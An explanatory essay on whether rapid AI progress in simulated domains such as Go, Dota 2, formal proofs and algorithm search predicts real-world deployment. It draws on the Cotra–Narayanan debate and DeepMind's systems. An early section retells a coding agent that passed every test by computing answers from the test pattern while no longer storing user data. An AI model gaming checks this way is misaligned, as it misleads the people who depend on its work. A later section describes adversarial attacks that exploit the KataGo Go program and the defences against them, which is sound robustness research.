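# Whether rapid progress in simulated domains predicts the pace of real-world AI deployment

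## What it would mean for simulated progress to predict deployment

Many of the best-known results in artificial intelligence come from simulated domains, which are software environments with fixed rules and automatic scoring where a system can make many attempts at little expense. Examples include board games, video games, driving simulators and large sets of programming problems that a computer can mark. In some of these domains, AI systems have gone from beginner to superhuman within hours. Useful real-world work, such as driving passengers through a city or handling a company's purchases, has often taken far longer to arrive. Some forecasters treat fast progress in simulation as an early sign of fast progress everywhere, while others think conditions in the real world determine the pace of deployment.

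### Why learning in software is fast

The usual training method in these settings is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The system acts, the environment returns a score, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that behaviour that earned a high score becomes more likely. Researchers describe the setting mathematically as a Markov decision process. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, give the standard form: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule T(s′ | s, a) for the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In chess, a state is a position, an action is a legal move, the transition covers the move and the opponent's reply, and the reward arrives when the game ends. The system's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π. Training searches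 for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward and later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as one that comes at once.

This definition also covers physical systems, such as a delivery van, which passes through states and takes actions. But attempts are much easier to run and repeat in software. A developer can run thousands of copies of a game in parallel, return any of them to the starting position instantly, and discard the ones that went badly. A simulated crash uses only a little electricity. The program that runs the game also records who won, so every attempt yields an exact score without a human judge. In self-play, a system improves by playing against copies of itself, so it needs no outside opponent, and its opponent gets stronger as it does. According to Steve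 Newman's *Lab vs. Life*, AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's self-play program for board games, needed about three hours of training to play chess better than any human.

The AI researcher Jason Wei generalized the point about scoring in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, arguing that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei reasons that anyone who can verify solutions can also build a reinforcement-learning environment. A task is checkable if software can score its result quickly and reliably. Checkable tasks also make good benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems.

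An exact score can still measure the wrong thing. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells a case from the computer scientist Ion Stoica, in which a coding agent made a simple database about six times faster and passed all the tests. Nobody had written down that the database must store its users' data, and the new version had stopped doing so. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the program could calculate the answer to each request instead of looking it up.

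Engineers who work with robots have a name for the wider problem, the reality gap: the differences between a simulator and the world it stands for, and the loss of performance they cause. Liu and colleagues measure that loss as

G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π)

where ψ is any measure of performance, taken once in simulation (s) and once in reality (r). They trace the loss to four places where simulator and world can differ. The system may observe less than it did in training, or observe it through noise. Its actions may come out late or imprecisely. The world may respond to them in unfamiliar ways, and the reward may leave out something that people care about. The same scheme covers software agents, meaning language models that operate tools such as search engines or booking systems. For an agent of this kind, the noise is typing errors, the trouble with actions is a menu of near-identical tools, the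 unfamiliar response is a server that times out, and the missing reward is the money and time that each step uses up.

A tool's performance can fall sharply between testing and deployment even when no simulator is involved. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes a tool that the software company Epic built to predict sepsis. The tool looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, so during validation it drew on information that a hospital would not have when it needed the warning.

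### Simulated success, demonstration and deployment

A simulated success is a high score inside the environment where the system trained, such as AlphaZero's success at chess. A real-world demonstration shows that a system can do something useful outside that environment at least once, usually under conditions its makers chose. For example, AI agents have written a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counts it among projects that would take a person weeks or months, and adds that the agents did not do them perfectly. Deployment is routine use by people who depend on the result, as when a social-media company relies on a machine-learning model to choose what its users see each day.

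The deployment lag is the time from the first success in simulation or demonstration to deployment. Its length depends on how much use counts as routine. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a survey in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024. Most of them used it rarely, and total use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. A forecaster who counts users will therefore find a much shorter lag than one who counts hours.

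Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process differently, into invention (new methods), innovation (products built on them), adoption (a person or firm deciding to use a product) and diffusion (the spread of use through society, with the changes in firms, laws and habits that this requires). In slides on the same theme, Narayanan pairs each stage with its own kind of measurement: benchmarks for methods, uplift studies (which give a tool to some workers and withhold it from others) for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for what comes after. On this scheme, anyone who forecasts economic change from a benchmark score is skipping innovation and adoption and guessing at diffusion.

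### Three kinds of prediction

The statement that simulated progress predicts deployment can mean several things, and people who argue about it often slide from one to another.

The weakest version of the claim is that if a system can do something in simulation, some system will eventually do it in the real world. One real-world success confirms this for that task, but refuting it is much harder because success could still come later.

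Another version of the claim is that the system that scores higher in simulation will also do better in reality. To test it, researchers need to score several systems in both settings and compare the two rankings. The size of the reality gap does not matter much, because if every robot loses 30 points when it leaves the simulator, the best one in simulation is still the best one on the factory floor. The ranking can change when the losses are unequal, and Liu and colleagues reproduce figures that show how unequal they can be. In the test, language models had to call software tools, first on instructions in English and then on the same kind of instructions in other languages. GPT-5 made errors on 13.5% of the English tasks and Qwen3-Next-80B on only 5.5%. In Chinese, GPT-5's error rate rose to 28.5% and Qwen's to 46.5%. Of the five models compared, GPT-5 came fourth in English and first in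 Chinese. Both halves of the test are benchmarks, so the result is not direct evidence about deployment, but a buyer with Chinese-speaking customers who chose by the English scores would have passed over the model that made the fewest errors in Chinese.

The version that matters most to forecasters is about timing, meaning how soon a capability that appears in simulation will reach the real world, or how fast it will improve there. Evidence for existence or ranking does not settle this, and neither does measuring the reality gap, because the formula for G(π) does not include calendar time. A small gap could take ten years to close if every correction required a season of field trials, while a large one might close in a month if engineers could simulate whatever was missing. Self-driving cars are the standard example of the difference between existence and timing, because they do work, but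 only after more than two decades of development.

### The speed-limit thesis

Narayanan and Kapoor's speed-limit thesis is that deployment should often be slow because AI must learn many tasks from real use. They accept that building a new application now takes far less effort in some fields, such as translation, where language models made the software almost trivial to build. They deny that this happens where a task is hard to simulate and errors have serious consequences. They point out that self-driving cars, like self-play systems, improved through a feedback loop. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the software. But safety limited how much each round could expand on the last, so a loop that took AlphaZero a few hours took the car industry more than twenty years.

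That comparison is less even than it looks, because the hours cover one training run of a program that had years of research behind it, whereas the two decades cover the whole history of a technology. Comparing the full development history of each would be fairer, and would shrink the ratio a good deal. The mechanism does not depend on the ratio, though, because developers will go slowly if each round of learning puts someone at risk.

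The argument also applies to tasks in which nobody gets hurt. Much of an organisation's knowledge is in its employees' heads and has never been written down. An AI system would have to learn it on the job, perhaps separately in each firm, and firms may not want to share their data with an AI company. This prevents the parallel learning that makes simulators so productive.

People and institutions take time to reorganise around any new technology, however well it works. This second source of delay is often discussed alongside the speed-limit thesis but is separate from it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay uses the example of electric power, which brought factories little gain for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, until owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. This kind of delay would persist even if an AI system arrived fully trained,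 so late deployment alone does not show that the system still had something to learn from the world.

### What Cotra and Narayanan expected

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy and now at the AI evaluation organisation METR, put the opposing case to Narayanan in April 2025, in a conversation published in the magazine *Asterisk* as *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* She grants that AI products of the day needed a lot of training on their particular application, but asks what would happen if that changed. If a system learned how to learn by training mostly on games, code and other simulated domains, it might need very little experience of any messy real task. She suggests that ten million rounds of assorted video games might cut the real-world examples needed to train it as a lawyer or an engineer from ten million to ten thousand. The figures are invented,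 but a saving anywhere near that size would remove most of the speed limit.

Narayanan replied that AI systems can learn to handle edge cases, the rare situations a designer does not foresee, but will often have to do so inside real organisations doing real tasks. He also distinguished how hard data is to collect from how serious errors are, which Cotra's question had treated together. An online shop, for example, produces plenty of data, but every wrong order costs somebody money. He thought the seriousness of errors explained why tools that research a topic and write a report were already more useful than agents that shop on the web, since a reader can ignore a bad paragraph.

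They also disagreed about why agents were unreliable. Narayanan described a capability-reliability gap, the difference between doing a task some of the time and doing it dependably, and expected it to close slowly. Cotra suspected that agents lacked one or two specific abilities, above all noticing and correcting their own mistakes and learning from few examples. If those abilities reached human level, reliability might follow without a long period of learning from real-world data. Narayanan conceded that slow closure was only the most likely outcome in his view, not a logical necessity.

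He described specific evidence that would change his mind. Significant generalisation from games to open-ended tasks would count against the speed-limit thesis, as would truly convincing simulations. So would any real-world skill developed purely or mostly in a lab, such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. Cotra asked about an agent that could shop or plan a wedding reliably but too slowly and expensively to sell. He said this would be "super convincing" because he did not expect cost to remain a barrier for long. A general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would also have shifted his view, as would evidence that AI companies were letting their own systems make decisions across broad areas of the business.

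Cotra did not name an observation that would change her view, but she proposed transfer as the test between the two outlooks. She complained that nobody could measure it well, because outsiders can't tell whether a model has carried a skill into new territory without knowing what was in its training data, which the companies do not publish. She also described a spectrum that runs from a developer inventing a single brilliant algorithm in a basement to every job requiring billions of its own data points. She hoped the truth lay towards the data-heavy end, where harms would show up first in small forms, but thought it plausible that AI would end up close to the single-algorithm end. By her framing, evidence that each new job kept needing its own mass of real-world data should reassure her.

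Some of these tests now have partial results. In January 2026 Cotra gave AI an 80% chance of being able to organise a child's birthday party for about twenty guests by the end of the year, and a 20% chance of managing a wedding for a hundred. In August, Cotra (2026) reviewed her forecasts in *Hurtling through 2026*. She judged the wedding still far off, because the commercial incentive was obvious and she would have heard if AI had managed one. She called the party unclear, because every component seemed to be there but nobody appeared to be doing it. Overall, she placed logistics roughly on track with her predictions, mathematics well ahead and games a bit ahead. In June, Anthropic's model Fable had finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* in about fifty hours of play.

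We would expect that ordering, with the checkable tasks in front, if the speed-limit thesis were true, but it is only weak evidence for the thesis. "Ahead of forecast" measures how surprised one forecaster was, and Cotra had already assumed in January that weddings would be hard. She also notes that she chose milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI too.

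Narayanan and his co-authors have meanwhile put more weight on institutions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. But the bottleneck they emphasise most is how fast people and organisations can change, rather than what the systems have yet to learn. If they are right, an AI system could learn everything it needs in simulation, and a hospital or law firm could still take years to reorganise around it.

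## Go and video games: what self-play mastered and what it was taken to show

A game program needs no customers, permits or retrained staff, so games show how fast an AI system can learn when nothing outside the software delays it. The best-known results came from programs trained wholly or partly by self-play, which by 2019 had beaten the best humans at Go, poker and the video game *Dota 2*. Observers drew opposite conclusions from these results about how fast AI would advance elsewhere.

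### From backgammon to Go

Self-play is much older than these results. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) traces it to Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose checkers program in the 1950s learned partly by playing one side against the other. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, built TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that found unorthodox strategies and reached expert human level by playing itself. "TD" stands for temporal-difference learning, in which the program adjusts each estimate of who is winning toward the estimate it makes one move later.

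TD-Gammon had taught itself expert backgammon by 1992, but the same method did not conquer chess or Go within a few years. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) lists two Go programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, that learned by temporal differences from self-play and reached only a weak amateur level. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that NeuroChess, a temporal-difference program, won 13% of its chess games against GnuChess, a conventional program. Later self-taught chess programs played about as well as international masters, but they still relied on board features designed by people. Superhuman self-taught Go came about 25 years after expert self-taught backgammon, so TD-Gammon was good evidence that self-play could work but almost no help in predicting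 when it would work in the next game.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. DeepMind's first AlphaGo programs learned from human games before they played against themselves, and in March 2016 one of them beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, used no human games and started with the rules and a neural network set to random values.

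The network takes a board position s and returns p, a probability for each possible move, and v, an estimate between −1 and 1 of how the game will end for the player whose turn it is. Before training, both outputs are uninformative.

Before each move the program runs a tree search, which explores possible continuations in a copy of the game. AlphaGo Zero made 1,600 passes through the tree per move. On each pass it repeatedly chose the move a with the highest value of

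Q(s, a) + U(s, a)

where Q is the average estimate of the positions that the search has already reached through that move. U is a bonus that grows with the network's probability for the move and shrinks as the search tries the move more often. The search therefore begins with the moves the network favours and drifts towards the ones that turn out well. When a pass arrives at a position the search has not yet examined, the network evaluates it, and the program averages the result into every move along the path. At the end, the share of passes that went through each move gives a new set of probabilities, π. These are usually better than p, because they take account of what the opponent could do in reply.

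The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules supply the winner, z, which is +1 or −1. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search, and the third discourages extreme parameter values. If the network gave a move a probability of 10% and the search spent 60% of its passes on that move, training raises the network's probability towards 60%. The next search then starts roughly where the last one finished and uses its passes to look further ahead.

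Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength comes from its search. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the finished program scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the move its network rated highest. But the search works only because the program can calculate exactly which position follows from each move, and nobody can write a program that does this for a business negotiation.

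After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat that version 100–0. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted experts' moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. A second run with a larger network lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had used human data and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

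AlphaZero followed within two months. DeepMind removed the features that were specific to Go, such as rotating the board to get extra training examples, and applied the same algorithm to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess with a larger board. Silver and colleagues reported these results:

| Game | Time to overtake an earlier champion program | Self-play in the full run | 100-game match |
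|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 44 million games in 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | Under 2 hours (Elmo) | 24 million games in 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 8 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee) | 21 million games in 34 hours | 60 wins, 40 losses against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

The times are short partly because DeepMind generated the games in parallel on 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips. Four hours on 5,000 chips is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip.

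The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game-player could be both general and strong. But only the training procedure was general. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the one that learned chess could not play shogi. A few months later, DeepMind's IMPALA came closer to a general player. This single system learned 57 Atari games and 30 three-dimensional levels, and practice at one game seemed to improve its play at others. However, it had practised all of those games, so the result does not show how well such an agent would play a game it had never seen.

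### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Board games are more orderly than most problems. *Dota 2* is an online game in which two teams of five players, each controlling one character, or hero, try to destroy the other team's base. Players see only the part of the map near their own units. OpenAI's *Dota 2* program, OpenAI Five, made about 20,000 decisions per game, each from among thousands of possible actions, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess and 150 in Go.

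*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a network that picked its actions directly, without tree search, and learned through a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization. It played its latest version in 80% of its training games and older versions in the rest. Winning was too rare a signal to learn from alone, so the team also rewarded events such as collecting gold, using their own knowledge of the game to decide how large each reward should be.

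The program learned from about two million frames of play every two seconds. The game runs at 30 frames per second, so that is at least 18 hours of play. At that rate, its 180 days of training come to more than 16,000 years of play.

On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0 in a best-of-three match. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, although 3,140 of those wins came when the human team abandoned the game. It won 99.0% of the remaining games.

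OpenAI Five mastered a much smaller version of Dota 2 than the one people play. It supported 17 of the 117 heroes, and since no hero can appear twice in a match, the full pool allows several billion times as many line-ups. OpenAI removed items that let a player control several units at once, and hand-written scripts decided which items and abilities to buy. At every step, the program also received a table of numbers containing all the information that a human has to find by looking around the screen and clicking. Berner and colleagues say they left out the multi-unit items to avoid extra technical complexity. They also thought the program could eventually have done better without the scripts, which may be right, but the match against OG did not test this.

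Even this simulator changed while the program was learning. The game's publisher kept releasing new versions, including one that OpenAI adopted eight days before the match with OG, and the team kept altering the network and the rewards. To avoid starting again each time, they developed a technique they called surgery, which fits a trained network to a changed environment without losing its skill. They used it more than twenty times in ten months. Afterwards they trained a new program from scratch with the final settings. This took two months and about a fifth of the computation, and the new program beat the original in more than 98% of games. Like AlphaZero's few hours, the two months cover only a single run, so the ten months and the work before them are a better guide to how long a new domain will take.

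In February 2018, Quanta Magazine described competing with the top players of *StarCraft II*, a war game with a similarly hidden map, as beyond the reach of AI. By the end of 2019, Berner and colleagues credited DeepMind's AlphaStar with professional-level play. AlphaStar used more human knowledge than AlphaZero, since its training drew on statistics from recorded human games. It also replaced plain self-play with a league, a population of agents in which some trained specifically to beat certain others.

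### What observers concluded in 2017

DeepMind (2017) presented AlphaGo Zero as a step towards algorithms for problems where human knowledge is too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. The computer scientist Satinder Singh took it to suggest that systems based on reinforcement learning can do much better than those that rely on human expertise (commentary quoted in Axios, *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans*, 2017).

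Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, had debated the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", a scenario in which one AI system improves so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge and on many specialised components from many companies. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that the new program counted against Hanson's view in three ways. It discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it. One laboratory built it from a simple design, without a market of suppliers. And in about two years, computer Go went from never seriously threatening a professional to far surpassing all of them, without any AI system redesigning itself.

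Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system that allows self-play. He suggested that a defender of slow progress could still argue that the real world contains many facts that are hard to learn, however fast a machine thinks. He wanted that assumption written down so that people could watch for evidence against it. The assumption is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's later argument about tasks that AI must learn from real use.

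Hanson replied that AI had often progressed quickly in narrow domains, but its average progress across all domains had been slow. Computer science already had simple, general tools that outperform people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. AlphaGo Zero added one more, and Hanson expected others. But most useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, and managing that complexity is the hard part. Hanson thought the best evidence would be systems that were both strong and broad, and AlphaGo Zero was not broad.

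Results from later games support parts of each argument. AlphaZero's move to chess and shogi fits Yudkowsky's view that a simple method can spread quickly. OpenAI Five fits it too, since Berner and colleagues attribute their success mainly to running existing methods on a much larger scale. The results give less support to the claim that human knowledge is dispensable, because OpenAI Five relied on scripts and hand-chosen rewards, and AlphaStar relied on human games. Language models, which are far more general than any of these programs, also begin by training on an enormous amount of human writing.

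DeepMind's lead in Go did not last long either. By 2019 other developers had released superhuman Go programs of the same type, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo, which was created by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street. The AI researcher Eric Jang, who rebuilt AlphaGo with modern tools, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that KataGo cut the computation needed to train a very strong self-taught program about 40-fold. This history is hard to reconcile with one laboratory pulling permanently ahead. However, Yudkowsky was most worried about a lead that helps a laboratory make its next advance faster, and DeepMind could not use its lead in Go that way.

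None of these programs could do anything outside its own game, so their success neither refuted nor confirmed Hanson's main point. Systems that each do one thing cannot show whether a broad system would need to be complicated.

### Which features of Go mattered

Other researchers asked what made games so easy to learn. Noam Brown, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quanta Magazine that most real-world strategic situations involve hidden information, whereas chess and Go players see the whole board. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington contrasted the goal of winning a game, which can be scored as plus one, with the goals of a self-driving car, which has to obey the law, arrive promptly and weigh risks to human life. Chelsea Finn, who worked on robot arms at Berkeley, said that all the successes had come "in settings where you can perfectly simulate the world".

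Hidden information turned out to be a weak barrier for AI. Brown himself had helped to build Libratus, which won $1.7 million from four professional poker players over 20 days in January 2017, and *Dota 2* and *StarCraft II* also hide much of the state of play. AI could also handle long games, as OpenAI Five showed by making 20,000 decisions in a game of *Dota 2*. A forecaster who assumed in 2017 that AI needed full information or short games would have expected progress to stall too early.

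Every one of these successes had a clear goal and an exact simulator. Berner and colleagues hypothesise that their methods could solve any continuous contest between two opposing teams, provided developers can run hundreds of thousands of copies of it in parallel. This is a bold claim about games, but most work does not meet that condition. That condition also helps to explain why the game results divided people. The experiments showed that self-play can master contests far more complicated than Go, but they did not test what happens when the simulator is wrong.

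### Beating superhuman Go programs

Even in a perfect simulator, a program can face unfamiliar conditions if its opponent plays strangely. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their method was much like AlphaZero's, except that each program trained against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. It could query KataGo's network for its response to any position but had no access to the network's parameters.

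Their first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game early, while KataGo was behind on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without tree search, and training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. A simple rule about when KataGo could pass stopped the attack completely.

The second attacker was harder to stop. It got KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. With KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than any human, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, a setting that takes over an hour per move on good home hardware. Yet the attacker is weak at Go in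 general, so amateur players beat it easily.

People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions of this kind. The original attacker stopped winning, but after further training it was back to 47% against the repaired program at 4,096 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three more thorough repairs:

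- **Continued training on known attacks.** KataGo's own programme of repairs had gone on for another year or so. A new attacker beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 positions per move, using a different trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. A new ring attack beat the May 2024 version 56% of the time at 65,536 positions per move.
- **An arms race.** The researchers trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, then won 81% of games at 512 positions per move. At 4,096 positions it won only 4%, but the attacker from the ninth round still won 42% at 65,536.
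- **A different network.** KataGo's network is of a type that examines small patches of the board first, which might make it misjudge large rings. The researchers built a Go program on a vision transformer, a type that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It lost 78% of games to a ring attack.

The repairs did make attacks harder, and more search helped. But the defenders kept losing to slight variations on the attacks, which any human would have handled the same way as the originals. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is a likely cause. A program that only plays opponents like itself may never have to evaluate the positions those opponents avoid, even over millions of games.

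If so, more varied opponents should help, and some evidence suggests they do. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests in which researchers froze a trained agent and trained an exploiter to beat it. Agents trained with two-player methods, including leagues like AlphaStar's, were mostly harder to exploit than one that had trained alone. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, a method that varies both the environment and the opponent during training. More practice alone may not be enough. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary removed selected moves from self-play agents in several games, including small poker-like ones, and the agents did not recover with further training. Within one family of poker games, targeted removal did 2.2 times as much damage as random removal in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in a game with 5,531.

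Because these attacks are deliberate, they provide little evidence of how often a system will fail in ordinary use. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo as a training partner since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. That is reassuring for a Go player who wants a coach, but it would worry a bank considering an automated trading system. Three years of heavy use had failed to reveal a flaw that a person could learn to exploit from game records, and the bank's opponents would have a reason to look for such a flaw in its system.

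## Proofs and algorithms: domains where the training environment is the real task

A program that wins at Go in a simulator has won a real game, but the win benefits few people outside the game. Proofs and algorithms are as easy to practise on a computer, and they produce something people already want. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the earlier ones. Lean, a checker that many mathematicians use, applies the same test to a professor's proof as to one from an AI system in training, so anything that passes during training is already a proof. Similarly, a computer that times a sorting routine runs the actual routine on the sort of machine its users will have. Simulated performance ψₛ and real performance ψᵣ are therefore the same measurement, and the reality gap, G(π), is zero. If fast progress in software predicts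 useful work in any domain, it should do so in these.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's method to proofs in Lean. A board position becomes the list of statements still to be proved. A move becomes a tactic, an instruction such as "use induction on n", which proves one of those statements or replaces it with simpler ones. A network suggests tactics, a tree search tries combinations of them, and the training signal comes from Lean, which accepts or rejects the finished proof.

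Training a prover requires a supply of problems, whereas chess always starts from the same position. In *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were wrong, but the system could still try to prove or disprove them.

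In July 2024, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Google DeepMind (2024) rated this as silver-medal level. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the hardest in the contest. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get nine hours in total.

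Research use followed in a little under two years. *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search* (2026) tested agents that combine a language model with Lean. The best agent resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. By May 2026, researchers were using the best agent in fields from graph theory to quantum optics. A basic agent that alternated between writing a proof and checking it in Lean also solved the nine Erdős problems, but it cost more on the hardest ones.

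### AlphaTensor and AlphaDev

DeepMind also turned the search for better algorithms into a game. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices (square grids of numbers) the school way takes eight multiplications, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Any such method with R multiplications corresponds to a way of writing a fixed three-dimensional array of numbers, T, as a sum of R simple terms:

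T = u₁⊗v₁⊗w₁ + … + u_R⊗v_R⊗w_R

Each term describes one multiplication. The lists u and v specify which entries of the two matrices to combine before multiplying, and w specifies which entries of the answer the product goes into. In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi and colleagues (2022) had their program, AlphaTensor, start with T and subtract one term per move until only zeros remained. The terms subtracted in a finished game form a correct algorithm. AlphaTensor lost a point for each move, which favored algorithms with fewer multiplications.

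AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, two fewer than Strassen's method, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, and most numerical software does not use that arithmetic. Saving a multiplication can also be worthless if it requires extra additions or moves more data. When Fawzi and colleagues rewarded measured running time instead, AlphaTensor found methods that multiplied large matrices 10–20% faster than the usual ones on two chips. They reported no use in production software.

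AlphaDev reached production much faster. In its training game, it built a sorting routine one machine instruction at a time, and its score combined correct output with speed. Five distinct items can arrive in only 120 orders, so a computer can test a routine on all of them. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz et al., 2023) reported a routine for three items with 17 instructions instead of 18. The new routines made sorting up to 70% faster for very short lists and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 items. The maintainers of a standard library for the programming language C++ accepted the code in 2022, more than a year before the paper appeared.

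AlphaDev and AlphaTensor came from the same laboratory, adapted the same method and faced no reality gap. But AlphaDev's sorting routine could directly replace an existing one because it takes the same input and returns the same output. Programmers who use the library therefore got the faster version without changing anything. AlphaTensor's best-known result improved a number that matters to mathematicians but not to most users of matrix software.

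### AlphaEvolve and Google's data centres

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can be used on any problem for which someone can write a scoring program. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, AlphaEvolve keeps a population of candidate programs. A language model alters some of the better ones, an evaluator scores the results, and the best go back into the population. The language model does not have to learn anything during the search, because the improvements accumulate in the programs.

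One of the first uses of AlphaEvolve was scheduling jobs in Google's data centres. When a machine runs out of memory while its processors are half idle, the spare processing power can't be used, and a better rule for assigning jobs to machines can recover some of it. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) scored candidate rules on a simulator that replayed records of past work. There could have been a reality gap, because next month's jobs might not look like last month's. The team tested the winning rule on more recent jobs before Google installed it, and measurements across its data centres then agreed with the simulator. The rule recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average and had been in use for more than a year when DeepMind announced it.

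The transfer went smoothly, but Google had advantages that most organisations lack. It owned both the machines and the records, and a poor schedule would have wasted computing time without hurting anyone. Engineers could also read the rule before they installed it, which is partly why Novikov and colleagues preferred it to a neural network.

The search is quick, but preparing it may take a long time. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which concerns code for computing on encrypted data, lists the expert instructions, starting program and evaluator that a programmer has to supply first. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that specialists using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering unstated constraints and working out which rewards led to valid solutions. That time is part of the deployment lag, although it would not appear on a chart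 of AlphaEvolve's scores.

### The mathematics of 2026

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) notes that this did not necessarily matter for research, since Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers. But mathematicians who then tried the models found that they could help produce new results, sometimes doing in a day what had once taken weeks or months.

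On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. Almost all the results came from a single agent given a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. It also reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

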